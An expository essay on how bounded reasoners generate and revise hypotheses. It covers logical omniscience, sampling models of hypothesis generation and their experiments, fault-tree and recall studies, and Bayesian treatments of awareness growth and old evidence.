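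Testing whether a number of about 100 digits is prime shows how a probability can change by exact rules. Near 10¹⁰⁰, roughly one number in 230 is prime, so this is a sensible starting probability for a number with no obvious special features, though not for one that ends in 4, which is divisible by 2. The Miller–Rabin test picks a smaller number at random and uses it in a calculation. A prime always passes, and a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. If the number passes ten independent rounds, the evidence favours "prime" by at least 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, to 1. The starting odds of 229 to 1 against the number being prime then become odds of at least 4,500 to 1 in favour.

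The reasoner has learned only one thing about the world outside the calculation, which is what random numbers came up. Her credence still rose from under 0.5% to more than 99.9%, and she could defend each step with Bayes' theorem.

Good and Hacking mostly agree, but Hacking focuses on which credences a person may have at a given moment, and Good on how they change. Both have to apply the rule that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities only to sentences the person has seen to be equivalent. Neither gives a general method for deciding how much a given thought should change a credence. Somebody had already proved how often composite numbers pass the primality test, but chess players have no comparable theorem about positions that look promising after five minutes of thought.

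### Limiting the sentences or the steps

In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed limiting the sentences a person reasons with, whereas Hacking starts from whatever she happens to know. Roughly, a proof counts only if she can carry it out using sentences from a limited set. Her credences must satisfy the probability axioms with respect to the implications that such proofs establish, but she may violate an implication whose proof needs a sentence from outside the set.

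For example, the set might contain "N is even" and "N shares a factor greater than 1 with 6", but nothing that connects being even with the factors of 6. She may then think the first more probable than the second. If she adds the missing steps, she can prove that the first implies the second and has to change her credences, although she has no new evidence about N. Gaifman accepted this consequence. He held that subjective probabilities shift with the context in which a person reasons, and he also sketched a way to assign them to statements of pure arithmetic.

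Unlike Hacking's theory, Gaifman's lets us state the limit on the reasoner without listing everything she has noticed. But inside that limit she is omniscient again. She has to respect any proof that exists within the set, even a long one she has never looked for. The tired waiter would be irrational by this standard, since everything he needs is in front of him. The theory therefore suits someone who has thought a small problem through completely and ignored everything else, as people often do with textbook exercises but not with most of their beliefs.

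Bjerring and Skipper (2020) limit the amount of reasoning. They ask what a person can infer with her cognitive resources, which one can measure by the number of steps in a deduction. This distinguishes a one-line consequence from a two-hundred-page proof, which Hacking's theory could not do. It also needs more information about the person, including which rules count as one step for her and how many steps she can manage. A step that an expert takes without noticing may take a beginner ten minutes, so the numbers would differ from person to person, and there is no agreed way to measure them.

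### Which consequence to derive next

All of these theories allow a reasoner to be ignorant of some consequences of what she knows, and most specify what her credences should be once she has derived one, but they don't specify which one she should derive. Icard asks why a reasoner should take one step rather than another, a question to which he thinks philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention. He distinguishes it from two more familiar questions about inference: what follows from what, and how a physical mechanism could carry out the reasoning.

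He finds the problem in Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing observed that a logical system permits a very large number of steps at every stage, and that the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both reason soundly. A footling reasoner who knows p can derive "p or q", then "p or q or r", and continue like this for the rest of his life without making an error, and his credences would still satisfy Hacking's axioms.

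The number of options grows quickly even without such padding. Someone who knows 1,000 relevant facts can form 499,500 pairs from them. If only one pair leads to the answer and she tries them in random order, she will need about 250,000 attempts on average. Bjerring and Skipper could correctly say that the answer is one step away, but she would still be unlikely to find it soon.

Icard proposes to treat inference as a kind of action, which is worth taking if it helps the reasoner reach a goal. The waiter could infer many things from the two answers he has heard, and he infers who gets the third dish because he has to put it down in front of someone. His goal is almost enough to determine which inference to make. The contestant with five minutes to factor 8051 also had a clear goal, but he could not work out from it that he should think of 8100.

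## Why a short search misses likely hypotheses

The contestant who tried to factor 8051 could not tell in advance which thought would help him. Another reasoner might be luckier, with hypotheses coming to her mind about in proportion to their probabilities. She will still miss likely hypotheses if she stops after a few.

Treat each thought as a random draw, or sample, from the possible hypotheses. A hypothesis with posterior probability p comes up on any one draw with probability p and fails to come up with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that N of them all miss it is

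(1 − p)ᴺ

| Posterior probability | Missed by 3 draws | Missed by 10 draws | Missed by 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A hypothesis with a 30% chance of being true matters for most decisions, and a reasoner who stops after three draws overlooks it about a third of the time. Less likely hypotheses can also have a large combined probability. Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 30% and seven others have 10% each. After three draws, the hypotheses not yet drawn have a combined probability of 61% on average, and after ten draws, 25%.

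These figures assume that the draws are independent, but one thought usually leads to the next. Suppose the reasoner returns to her current hypothesis four times out of five and otherwise makes a fresh draw. In the long run, each hypothesis still comes up in the right proportion. But if she has missed the 30% hypothesis so far, the next draw also misses it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.94. Ten draws therefore miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.94⁹, or about 40%, compared with 34% for just three independent draws.

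### Moving from one hypothesis to the next

It is also hard to make independent draws in the right proportions. To do so, a reasoner would need the posterior probability of each hypothesis, and Bayes' theorem calculates this by dividing by P(E), a sum over every hypothesis there is. If she could work out that sum, she would have no need to sample. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that people use something like the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that gets round the problem by comparing only two hypotheses at a time:

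1. Start with a hypothesis H. If the question mentions one, use that. Otherwise draw one at random according to the prior.
2. Propose another hypothesis H′, usually one similar to H.
3. If H′ is at least as probable as H, move to it. If it is less probable, move to it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay at H.
4. Count the current hypothesis as one sample, and go back to step 2.

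The ratio in step 3 is

P(E | H′) P(H′) / [P(E | H) P(H)]

Both posteriors contain P(E), so it cancels. The judged probability of a hypothesis is the share of samples in which it was the current one. After a long enough run, these shares are close to the true posterior, but after a short run they depend heavily on the starting point.

Bramley and colleagues' account of how people build concepts also relies on small changes. They suggest that it makes sense to propose similar hypotheses because, as with mutations, a larger random change to an idea that works is more likely to make it worse. They add that people store useful pieces of earlier ideas, so later small steps can take them further.

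### A patient with fever, nausea and fatigue

To illustrate the algorithm, Dasgupta and colleagues invented eight diseases, four respiratory and four gastrointestinal. A patient can have any combination of them, which gives 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. Each disease has its own chance of causing each symptom, and every symptom has a 1% chance of appearing without any of the diseases.

The patient has a fever, nausea and fatigue. The table shows what their numbers imply for each of six of the diseases, if the patient has only that disease and the doctor doesn't know whether there are other symptoms.

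| Disease | Prior | Chance of all three symptoms | Probability relative to food poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning | 20% | 5.9% | 1 |
| Cold | 20% | 1.0% | 0.17 |
| Respiratory flu | 10% | 2.2% | 0.16 |
| Stomach flu | 15% | 1.1% | 0.14 |
| Gastroenteritis | 10% | 0.055% | 0.004 |
| Stomach cancer | 5% | 0.0065% | 0.0002 |

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the doctor considers only these six diseases, one at a time, and that her next proposal is equally likely to be any of the other five. The correct probability that the patient has a gastrointestinal disease is then 77%.

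If she starts from food poisoning, she can leave the gastrointestinal group only by moving to a cold or respiratory flu. She proposes each of them one time in five and accepts it about one time in six, so after one step she is still in the group 93% of the time. If she starts from stomach cancer, every alternative is more probable, so she accepts whatever she proposes. Two of the five possible proposals are outside the group, so after one step she is still in it 60% of the time.

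The wording of the question can therefore change the answer. "Food poisoning, stomach flu or any other gastrointestinal disease" means the same as "a gastrointestinal disease", but it starts the search at two probable hypotheses. In the simulations, this raises the judged probability of gastrointestinal disease, an effect psychologists call subadditivity. Naming gastroenteritis and stomach cancer instead lowers the judged probability, an effect they call superadditivity. Both effects fade as the number of samples grows.

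A good starting hypothesis also stops the doctor from finding others. When she starts from food poisoning, she rejects about 90% of her proposals, and after ten proposals there is a 37% chance that she has rejected all of them. She would then be certain of food poisoning, although a cold and respiratory flu together have a probability of 23%. Dasgupta and colleagues note that frequent rejections show only that the proposals are worse than the current hypothesis. A better hypothesis may exist that she never proposes.

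This seems to be what happened to the food inspector. Contaminated strips explained her results much better than a careless kitchen did, so she would have moved to that hypothesis as soon as she proposed it, unless she had thought contamination extremely unlikely beforehand. The model therefore implies that she never proposed it, probably because small changes to the idea of a careless kitchen lead to other kitchen problems, such as a sick cook or a broken fridge.

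The model is less clear about what counts as having a hypothesis in mind. The algorithm must compare a proposed hypothesis with the current one before rejecting it, yet Dasgupta and colleagues count a hypothesis as generated only if the algorithm accepts it. If the doctor rejects a cold without noticing the comparison, she will report that she never thought of it. But she may well accept a cold the next time she compares it, whereas if she never proposed it, she needs to search more widely.

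The algorithm also accounts for some older findings. In 1994 the psychologist Derek Koehler reported that people gave lower probabilities to hypotheses they had come up with themselves than other people gave to the same hypotheses. In this model, people who came up with a hypothesis had visited alternatives on the way to it, while people who were given one started at a good hypothesis and tended to stay there. The difference disappeared when Koehler listed all the alternatives for everybody, which also fits the model because even a short search can visit every hypothesis on a small list.

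Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that averaging several guesses from one person reduces error, but less than averaging guesses from different people does. The model reproduces this result if each new guess starts from the hypothesis where the last one ended. Someone looking for a missing hypothesis would then do better to ask a colleague than to ask herself again, preferably before telling the colleague her own answer.

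### Four experiments with hidden objects

Any model with this much freedom can reproduce known results, so its new predictions are a better test. Dasgupta and colleagues used everyday scenes to test the effects of naming examples, because most people know roughly which objects are found together. For instance, a participant hears that an unseen scene contains a pillow, then estimates the probability that it also contains an object whose name starts with A. Some questions first list typical examples (an armchair, an alarm clock, an apple), some list atypical ones (an arch, an airplane, artichokes), and some list none.

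| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Typical examples | Atypical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 20 seconds per answer | raised estimates | lowered estimates |
| 2 | 180 | Same examples, different known objects | no significant effect | lowered estimates |
| 3 | 62 | 5 seconds, with a bonus for speed | raised estimates | lowered estimates |
| 4 | 69 | Three digits to remember | raised estimates | lowered estimates |

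In the first experiment, each participant answered nine questions, three of each kind. Both effects were moderate, at about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the differences between a participant's own answers.

The second experiment tested whether the effect comes from the examples themselves or from how well they fit the scene. A crosswalk is typical if the known object is a road and atypical if it is a sink, and a coffee maker is the reverse. As predicted, naming the same examples lowered estimates only in the scene where they did not fit. But naming examples that did fit did not raise estimates in either scene. The measurement was noisier because each participant answered only one question of each kind, though there were three times as many participants.

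The evidence is thus stronger for atypical examples than for typical ones, and earlier work supports this. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that atypical examples lowered estimates, but their evidence that typical examples raised them came from a single question about guns sold in hardware stores, with a staple gun as the example. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that they found the effect of typical examples because they set a deadline and Sloman's group did not. This can't be the whole explanation, because their second experiment had the same deadline as the first.

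The last two experiments tested the claim that people who take fewer samples show larger effects. If so, hurrying people or occupying part of their memory should strengthen the effects of both typical and atypical examples. The results only partly confirm this:

- Under time pressure, fast answers showed a larger effect of typical examples than slow answers did, but the effect of atypical examples did not differ significantly.
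- With digits to remember, the effect of atypical examples was larger than in the first experiment, but the effect of typical examples was not significantly different.

The paper's closing discussion states that time pressure strengthened the effect of atypical examples, which does not match its comparison of fast and slow answers. That comparison is also weak because the researchers split the answers by how long participants took, so the fast answers may have come from easier questions or less careful people. Randomly assigning deadlines within one experiment would have been a better test.

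Dasgupta and colleagues also estimated the number of samples by fitting the model to participants' answers. The best fit was 230 samples in the first two experiments, 170 under time pressure, and 110 when participants had to remember digits. They expected this decline, but they also refitted the number of hidden objects a participant considers, which fell from 6 to 3 to 2. Lowering one number may have partly the same effect on the fit as lowering the other. The algorithm also counts the current hypothesis again every time it rejects a proposal, so 230 samples include fewer than 230 different hypotheses.

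None of the four experiments tests whether people prefer proposals similar to their current hypothesis. The researchers had the model propose every hypothesis with equal probability so that they wouldn't have to guess which household objects count as similar. The evidence for local search comes from other findings, such as people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to an arbitrary number they have just seen.

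### Branches missing from a fault tree

Engineers use fault trees to list the ways a system can fail, grouped into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. It had branches for faults in the ignition system, the fuel system and so on, plus a catch-all for all other problems. One group imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same using a version of the tree with several branches removed.

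Suppose people who see the full tree assign 40 of the 100 failures to branches that the other group doesn't see. Those 40 failures still happen, so the other group should add 40 to the catch-all. But *Fault Trees* mainly found that people barely reacted to the missing branches. They also rated a branch as more important when it was presented as two branches.

The inspector could therefore have put a catch-all on her list and still been far too confident. Savage thought a catch-all was workable for someone who honestly considered it improbable, but people in this study apparently considered it improbable because they couldn't see what it contained.

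However, people could underestimate the catch-all even if they had thought of every missing cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirm that when branches are removed from a fault tree, people do not move all of those branches' probability to the catch-all. They consider three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure where a cause belongs, and might count a dead battery as a fault in the starting system. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Only the first explanation is a failure of search. The third might be reasonable, since a tree drawn by an expert usually includes the main causes.

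### Recalling hypotheses from memory

A rival account holds that people recall hypotheses from memory instead of constructing them. The best-known model of this kind is HyGene, which Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, introduced. What a person observes reminds her of similar past cases, and those cases bring up the hypotheses that went with them. She keeps the strongest few in working memory, the small store that holds what she is thinking about at the moment, and stops after too many attempts that turn up nothing new. She then judges a hypothesis by comparing its support with that of the rivals she has in mind:

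judged probability of H = support for H / (support for H + support for the recalled rivals)

Leaving out a rival hypothesis makes the denominator smaller and the judged probability higher. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, tested this with an imaginary diner. Participants saw what four regular customers ordered on 50 days, each from his own menu of eight dishes. On each menu, two dishes came up 10 times, two 8 times, two 4 times and two 3 times. They then judged the probability that each customer would order each dish on his menu. Each customer's eight probabilities should add up to 100%.

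If support is the number of orders, the formula shows how much a short list of rivals would inflate the total. A dish ordered 10 times out of 50 should get 20%. But if only the two most popular other dishes come to mind, with 10 and 8 orders, it gets 10/28, or 36%. When each of the eight dishes is judged this way, their probabilities add up to 188%. With the four most popular rivals in mind the total is 125%, and with all seven it is 100%.

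The 167 participants in the first experiment had to remember between one and eight letters while they judged. Their totals averaged 262% with one letter and 272% with eight. A second experiment, with 73 students, replaced the letters with a finger-tapping task that was either predictable or random. Without the two dishes that the researchers had used as prompts, the correct total was 88%, but the students' totals were 177% with the predictable task and 192% with the random one.

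Dividing people's attention raises their judgments, as the theory predicts, but only by 10 to 15 points. Most of the excess was already there when the extra task was easy, and the experiments don't show that failing to consider rival hypotheses caused all of it. In the first experiment, participants could answer only in steps of 10%, and even perfect answers rounded to the nearest step would have added up to 120%. Random errors in recall could also have contributed.

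*Probability judgment and subadditivity* (Dougherty and Hunter, 2003) gives more direct evidence about time. People judged the probability of each hypothesis separately, and their totals exceeded 100% by more under a time limit and by less if they had a larger working memory. Dougherty and Hunter conclude that a time limit cuts off the recall of alternatives. Dasgupta and colleagues instead changed the wording of a single question. Psychologists call both results subadditivity, but a person could show one without the other.

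In a third experiment, Sprenger and colleagues distracted participants while they learned the menus instead of while they judged. HyGene predicted that this would lower later judgments, because poor learning should weaken the memory of the dish in question more than it reduces the number of rivals. The judgments rose instead, and the number of rivals participants could generate accounted for the whole effect. This counts against that version of HyGene but supports the broader idea that missing rivals raise judged probabilities.

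### What would tell the two accounts apart

The sampling and recall accounts both predict that people in a hurry will consider fewer alternatives, so the effect of time pressure doesn't distinguish them. Both also predict that likely hypotheses will come to mind first. In *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation*, how early and how often physicians produced a diagnosis depended on both the symptoms and how common the disease was. An algorithm that samples from the posterior would produce this pattern, and so would a memory that contains more cases of common diseases.

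The effect of atypical examples is a better test. In a simple recall model, mentioning an atypical example such as stomach cancer can only add support to the gastrointestinal group, so it should never lower the group's judged probability. Dasgupta and colleagues found that atypical examples lowered estimates in all four experiments. This is good evidence against recall models in which judging one hypothesis doesn't affect which others come to mind. But Sloman and colleagues had already suggested that an atypical example distracts people from the typical ones, and a recall model could include this distraction without changing much else.

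The recall and sampling accounts differ most over hypotheses that a person has never met. A recall model has no past cases of them to retrieve, but a sampling model can build them from familiar parts. This matters in medicine because few doctors have seen every combination of even eight diseases. Researchers could teach people eight diseases separately, then show them a patient whose symptoms only an unfamiliar pair of those diseases would explain. If people named the pair about as readily as a familiar diagnosis of equal probability, recall of whole cases would not be enough to explain their answers. The diner experiments could not test this because participants had seen every dish on the menu.

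Another experiment could keep the symptoms the same but give people different first hypotheses and record what they think of next. If the next hypothesis resembles the first more than the symptoms alone would explain, the search is local. Even then, a defender of recall could reply that the first hypothesis serves as an extra reminder. Quite possibly, memory supplies the first hypothesis and small changes to it produce the later ones.

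### Which results hold for any bounded reasoner

The formula (1 − p)ᴺ applies to any person or computer program that draws hypotheses independently from the posterior. Likewise, any system that runs the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for a short time will give too much weight to its starting point. Starting the search several times from unrelated hypotheses helps people and programs alike, because it replaces some dependent samples with independent ones.

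But a bounded reasoner doesn't have to sample. A computer can check all 256 combinations of eight diseases almost instantly and miss none. With 40 diseases there are more than a trillion combinations, and exact calculation in networks of this kind is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. A reasoner can also go through the candidates in a fixed order, as trial division does. Whether it misses an answer then depends on where the answer falls in that order rather than on how probable the answer was.

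The evidence on named examples, missing branches and working memory is about people, most of them students or paid volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. How much they neglect alternatives also depends on the question. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (*Psychological Science*) reports three experiments, one with medical professionals and two with undergraduates. Participants overlooked other causes when they predicted an effect from a given cause, but not when they judged how likely a cause was from its effect.

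The inspector overlooked a cause even though she was reasoning from an effect, the five positive strips. But these experiments compared two directions of reasoning about familiar situations, and she had settled on her two hypotheses by thinking about the kitchen, before she saw the results. Asking what else could turn five strips positive would have made her start again from the evidence.

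## Revising beliefs when a new hypothesis turns up

Once the food inspector has thought that the strips might be contaminated, she has to decide how strongly to believe it. She can't use Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood. She knows the likelihood, because contaminated strips would turn every test positive, but she has no prior for a hypothesis that was not on her list. Setting the prior to zero would be worse, because zero times any likelihood is zero, so no evidence could ever persuade her.

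The inspector has undergone awareness growth, which happens when a reasoner starts to consider a hypothesis that was not on her list before. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* why the standard theory does not cover it. To follow Bayes' rule is to become certain of what one has learned and leave every credence conditional on it unchanged. Both steps assume that one already had a credence in what was learned. If the inspector was certain that the strips worked, Bayes' rule would keep her certain of it whatever they showed. Hacking's axioms don't help either, because they describe a person with one language at one time. Pettigrew, a philosopher who has tried to extend the usual arguments for Bayes' rule to awareness growth, writes that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of how credences should respond to it.

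### Keeping some credence in reserve

A reasoner could prepare for such surprises by reserving some credence for hypotheses it has not yet considered. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists reason from a limited list of seriously proposed hypotheses, together with a catch-all for everything else. John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all. A new theory's prior comes out of the catch-all's credence, so the older theories' priors stay the same.

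Suppose a reasoner gives H1 a prior of 0.6, H2 a prior of 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. She then gets evidence E that has a probability of 0.1 under both H1 and H2. Nobody can say how probable E is under the catch-all, so call this x. Then

P(catch-all | E) = 0.1x / (0.09 + 0.1x)

x could be anything from 0 to 1. As it rises across that range, the catch-all's posterior rises from 0 to 53% and H1's falls from 67% to 32%. Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior, but that only adds another unknown to the formula.

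Steele and Stefánsson mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base the size of the reserve on a person's past experience of limited awareness. If an inspector's records show that 10 of her last 100 cases had a cause she hadn't listed, a reserve of 10% is reasonable. Karni and Vierø (2014), also economists, model how a person's choices could reveal how likely she thinks she is to discover something she cannot yet imagine. But neither method supplies x, because we can't infer what the missing hypothesis predicts from how often a list was incomplete.

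Earman himself was dissatisfied with shaving. If each new theory takes half of what is left in a reserve of 0.1, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets about 0.0001, even though arriving late doesn't make a theory less likely to be true. He also doubted that the method describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically unlike the old ones.

Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic doubt about whether the catch-all is well defined for the person who uses it. She would have to remove the possibilities on her list from the set of all possibilities, and she has no access to that set. *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, by De Canson, defends catch-alls and argues that orthodox Bayesianism can treat awareness growth as an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart. The inspector does seem to understand "none of these is right", and could often say afterwards whether it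 was true.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the moment after the discovery. When a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between her credences in the old ones should stay the same. If P is her credence before the discovery and P⁺ her credence after it, then for any two incompatible old hypotheses A and B,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

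The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a version of this rule. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022), he imagines someone who has carefully worked out the chances of two horses, Speedy and Steady, in what she thinks is a two-horse race. At the last minute she hears that a third horse is running, about which she knows nothing. She has to lower both horses' chances to give the third some chance of winning. But she has learned nothing that favours Speedy over Steady, so if she thought Speedy twice as likely to win as Steady, she should still think so.

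Now suppose the reasoner with H1 and H2 thinks of a third hypothesis, H3, under which the evidence she already has would have a probability of 0.9. She takes a prior of 0.05 for it from the catch-all. Leaving aside the other 0.05, whose likelihood is undefined, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood:

- H1: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- H2: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
- H3: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

These add up to 0.135, and dividing each by that total gives posteriors of 4/9 for H1, 2/9 for H2 and 1/3 for H3. H1 is still twice as probable as H2, as the rule requires. The posterior of 1/3 is the most H3 could have, and it would fall to 24% if the rest of the catch-all made the evidence certain.

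The rule does not determine the prior of H3, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Prior of H3 | Posterior of H1 | Posterior of H2 | Posterior of H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 17% | 50% |

The evidence and the likelihoods are the same in every row. A reasoner without a reserve could go further and give H3 a prior of 1/3, the average for a list of three hypotheses. If she scales down the other two priors so that all three sum to 1, H3's posterior is 82%.

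The sensible prior is the one she would have given H3 if she had thought of it before seeing the evidence. Sometimes she can estimate this from outside information, such as how often a manufacturer recalls a batch of strips. Otherwise she has to imagine that she hasn't seen the evidence, and research on hindsight bias suggests she will set the prior too high.

### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that keeping the old ratios is sometimes a mistake. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Then somebody points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, and an affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before.

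Suppose that before the sighting you gave an affair a probability of 2% and friendship 98%. You thought you had a 10% chance of seeing something like this if they were having an affair, and a 0.05% chance if they were friends. The sighting then raises the probability of an affair to 80%. Now you realize that if they are friends, there is a 2% chance they are planning a party, in which case you would have a 20% chance of seeing this. That raises the likelihood of the sighting under friendship from 0.05% to about 0.45%, and the probability of an affair falls to 31%. Your original likelihood under friendship was wrong because it left out a way that friendship could explain the sighting, so the likelihood ratio was wrong too.

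A defender could reply that "they are friends" was a different claim before anyone thought of the party. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this would save the rule by making it uninteresting, since people naturally take the claim to be the same throughout. A defender could also reply that you should have thought of the party yourself, so you are only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson accept that in such cases a person may already have had most of what she needed for the inference, but hold that she could not make it until the new possibility supplied the rest.

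Bradley replies that you first become aware of the party, which doesn't change the ratios, and then work out what it implies, which may change them. Steele and Stefánsson had considered this move and rejected the second stage as an odd, spontaneous change with nothing to justify it. For a bounded reasoner, though, the second stage is ordinary, since it takes time to see what a new idea implies and credences can reasonably change as a result of thinking. Bradley's reply therefore seems right, but it makes the rule less useful, because the rule then describes your credences just after the thought occurs to you, and you normally act on the ones you have after thinking it through.

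Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem that Bradley's two stages don't solve. You are staying in a flat with its landlord and his tenant Bob, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord 50% and Bob 50%. As far as you know Bob is the only tenant, so you also give "the singer is a tenant" 50%. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. The landlord and Bob started with equal credences, so the rule requires them to stay equal. The same applies to "the landlord" and "a tenant". The singer must be one or the other, so each stays at 50%. Bob then also stays at 50%, which leaves no credence for the other tenant.

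The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equal, perhaps at 40% each, with 20% for the other tenant. Mahtani gives an example with the same structure in which this response would be wrong. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If you kept "heads" and "lion" equal, you would have to lower your credence in heads because tails comes in two designs. You should obviously keep heads at 50% and divide the other 50% between the lion and Stonehenge.

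The starting credences are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those credences can give the right answer in both. Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A guest who has often stayed in the flat would be astonished to meet another tenant, while a first-time visitor would be only mildly surprised, and this difference must come from something in their minds before the meeting.

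Bradley accepts the counterexample but not the explanation. He imagines never having heard of a quetzal and being disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". This disposition would give him no reason to think that quetzals have an even chance of being able to fly. He prefers a proposal that the philosopher Joe Roussos develops in *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024). The reasoner first decides how her old possibilities correspond to the new ones, and only then applies a rule about credences. In the flat example, the old "tenant" corresponds to Bob, and in the coin example, the old "tails" corresponds to tails with either design.

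This removes the contradiction, but the reasoner needs to know something about flats and coins to choose the right correspondence. Bradley admits that nobody has given a proper account of how to choose. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have relaxed the original theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities. Reverse Bayesianism is best treated as a default for cases like the horse race, where the new possibility doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the old ones.

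### Old evidence

The calculation for H3 used evidence that the reasoner already had, and standard Bayesianism has trouble with this too. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that if someone is already certain of E, then P(E) = 1 and

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H)

Scientists regularly count known facts in favour of new theories, as they did with Mercury's orbit and Einstein's theory of gravity. This conflicts with the rule that evidence E supports a hypothesis H only if P(H | E) is higher than P(H), because the two are equal once E is certain.

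Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, answered that scientists in such cases learn a logical relation, as the physicist in the earlier example did when she found that the theory implied the observation. But she already had a credence in the theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn object that answers like Garber's assume a person already has a credence in the new theory, and do not explain how she came to have one. The inspector's case shows this gap, because she saw that contaminated strips would explain her results as soon as she thought of them. She never had a credence in the hypothesis without also knowing the implication.

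Philosophers have attacked Garber's answer on other grounds. Van Fraassen (1988) considered it the main contender for a solution and argued against it. Later versions allow a theory to explain the evidence without strictly implying it, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Still, Garber's idea fits the case it was designed for, where someone has a theory and later learns what follows from it.

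### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn deal with the new hypothesis first, in a theory they call open-minded Bayesianism, which has two main versions. A "vocal" reasoner includes the catch-all in every calculation, using letters for its unknown prior and likelihood. When a new hypothesis arrives, she takes a prior for it from the catch-all and recalculates with all the old evidence, as in the example of H3. A "silent" reasoner leaves the catch-all out and states only credences conditional on the truth being on her list. When a new hypothesis arrives, she chooses a posterior p for it directly and multiplies each old posterior by 1 − p.

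The two methods can give the same result. Before she thinks of H3, a silent reasoner has posteriors of 2/3 for H1 and 1/3 for H2. If she gives H3 a posterior of 1/3, the others fall to 4/9 and 2/9. But she chose the 1/3 directly, so her calculation doesn't show how much the old evidence contributed to it. In the vocal calculation, H3 starts with 0.05 of the 0.95 assigned to the listed hypotheses, or about 5%, and rises to 33%. The increase measures how much the old evidence supports H3, which Glymour thought a Bayesian could not represent.

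Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, point out that if the catch-all's prior has no definite value, it is unclear whether it can limit how much prior the new hypothesis gets. More damagingly, they prove that open-minded Bayesians, in every version that Wenmackers and Romeijn propose, are not guaranteed to end up making accurate predictions, even after the true hypothesis has joined the list. A standard Bayesian whose list includes the truth from the start is practically certain to do so, at least if the hypotheses can be put in a numbered list.

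An endless supply of false hypotheses that fit the past can mislead a reasoner. Suppose she gives 0.9 to the true hypothesis that a coin is fair and keeps 0.1 in reserve for new hypotheses. After each toss, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the results so far, followed by heads forever. She gives the proposal made after toss t a prior of 0.05/t², so these priors always add up to less than the reserve. After 20 tosses, the latest proposal has a prior of 0.000125. But the results are certain if the proposal is true, while a fair coin gives them a probability of one in 1,048,576. The proposal is now about 146 times as probable as the fair coin, and she is almost sure that the next toss will be heads. Tails would refute it, but someone would then propose a new hypothesis that fits all the results.

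Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the theory by stopping new hypotheses from getting credit for old data. They limit the priors of new hypotheses and set each one's likelihood for past data equal to the probability the reasoner had given those data. In the example, this lowers H3's likelihood from 0.9 to 0.1, and its probability stays at about 5%. The repair restores a guarantee of accurate predictions in the long run, but it also prevents the inspector's five positive strips from supporting the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated.

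This is a serious drawback when there is a single new hypothesis with an obvious rationale. The coin example went wrong because someone chose each proposal to match the results. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, and the same person would have proposed any of the others if it had come up. If the reasoner had divided a prior probability of 0.05 equally among them, the one that matched would now be 18 times less probable than the fair coin. Contaminated strips, by contrast, could not have explained a mixture of positive and negative results, so the results could have counted against that hypothesis. The inspector should therefore use old evidence, but give a much lower prior to any hypothesis that someone could have adjusted to fit whatever happened. Estimating how much lower still takes judgement.

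### Hypotheses that other people suggest

The person proposing hypotheses may also want the reasoner to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose an investor gives 5% to every new hypothesis she hears and scales down the rest. Without offering any evidence, a salesman can raise her credence in a company's success from zero to 40% by describing ten ways it could succeed, or to 64% by describing twenty. Real people are less extreme, but in three of the four experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues, just naming typical examples raised people's estimates.

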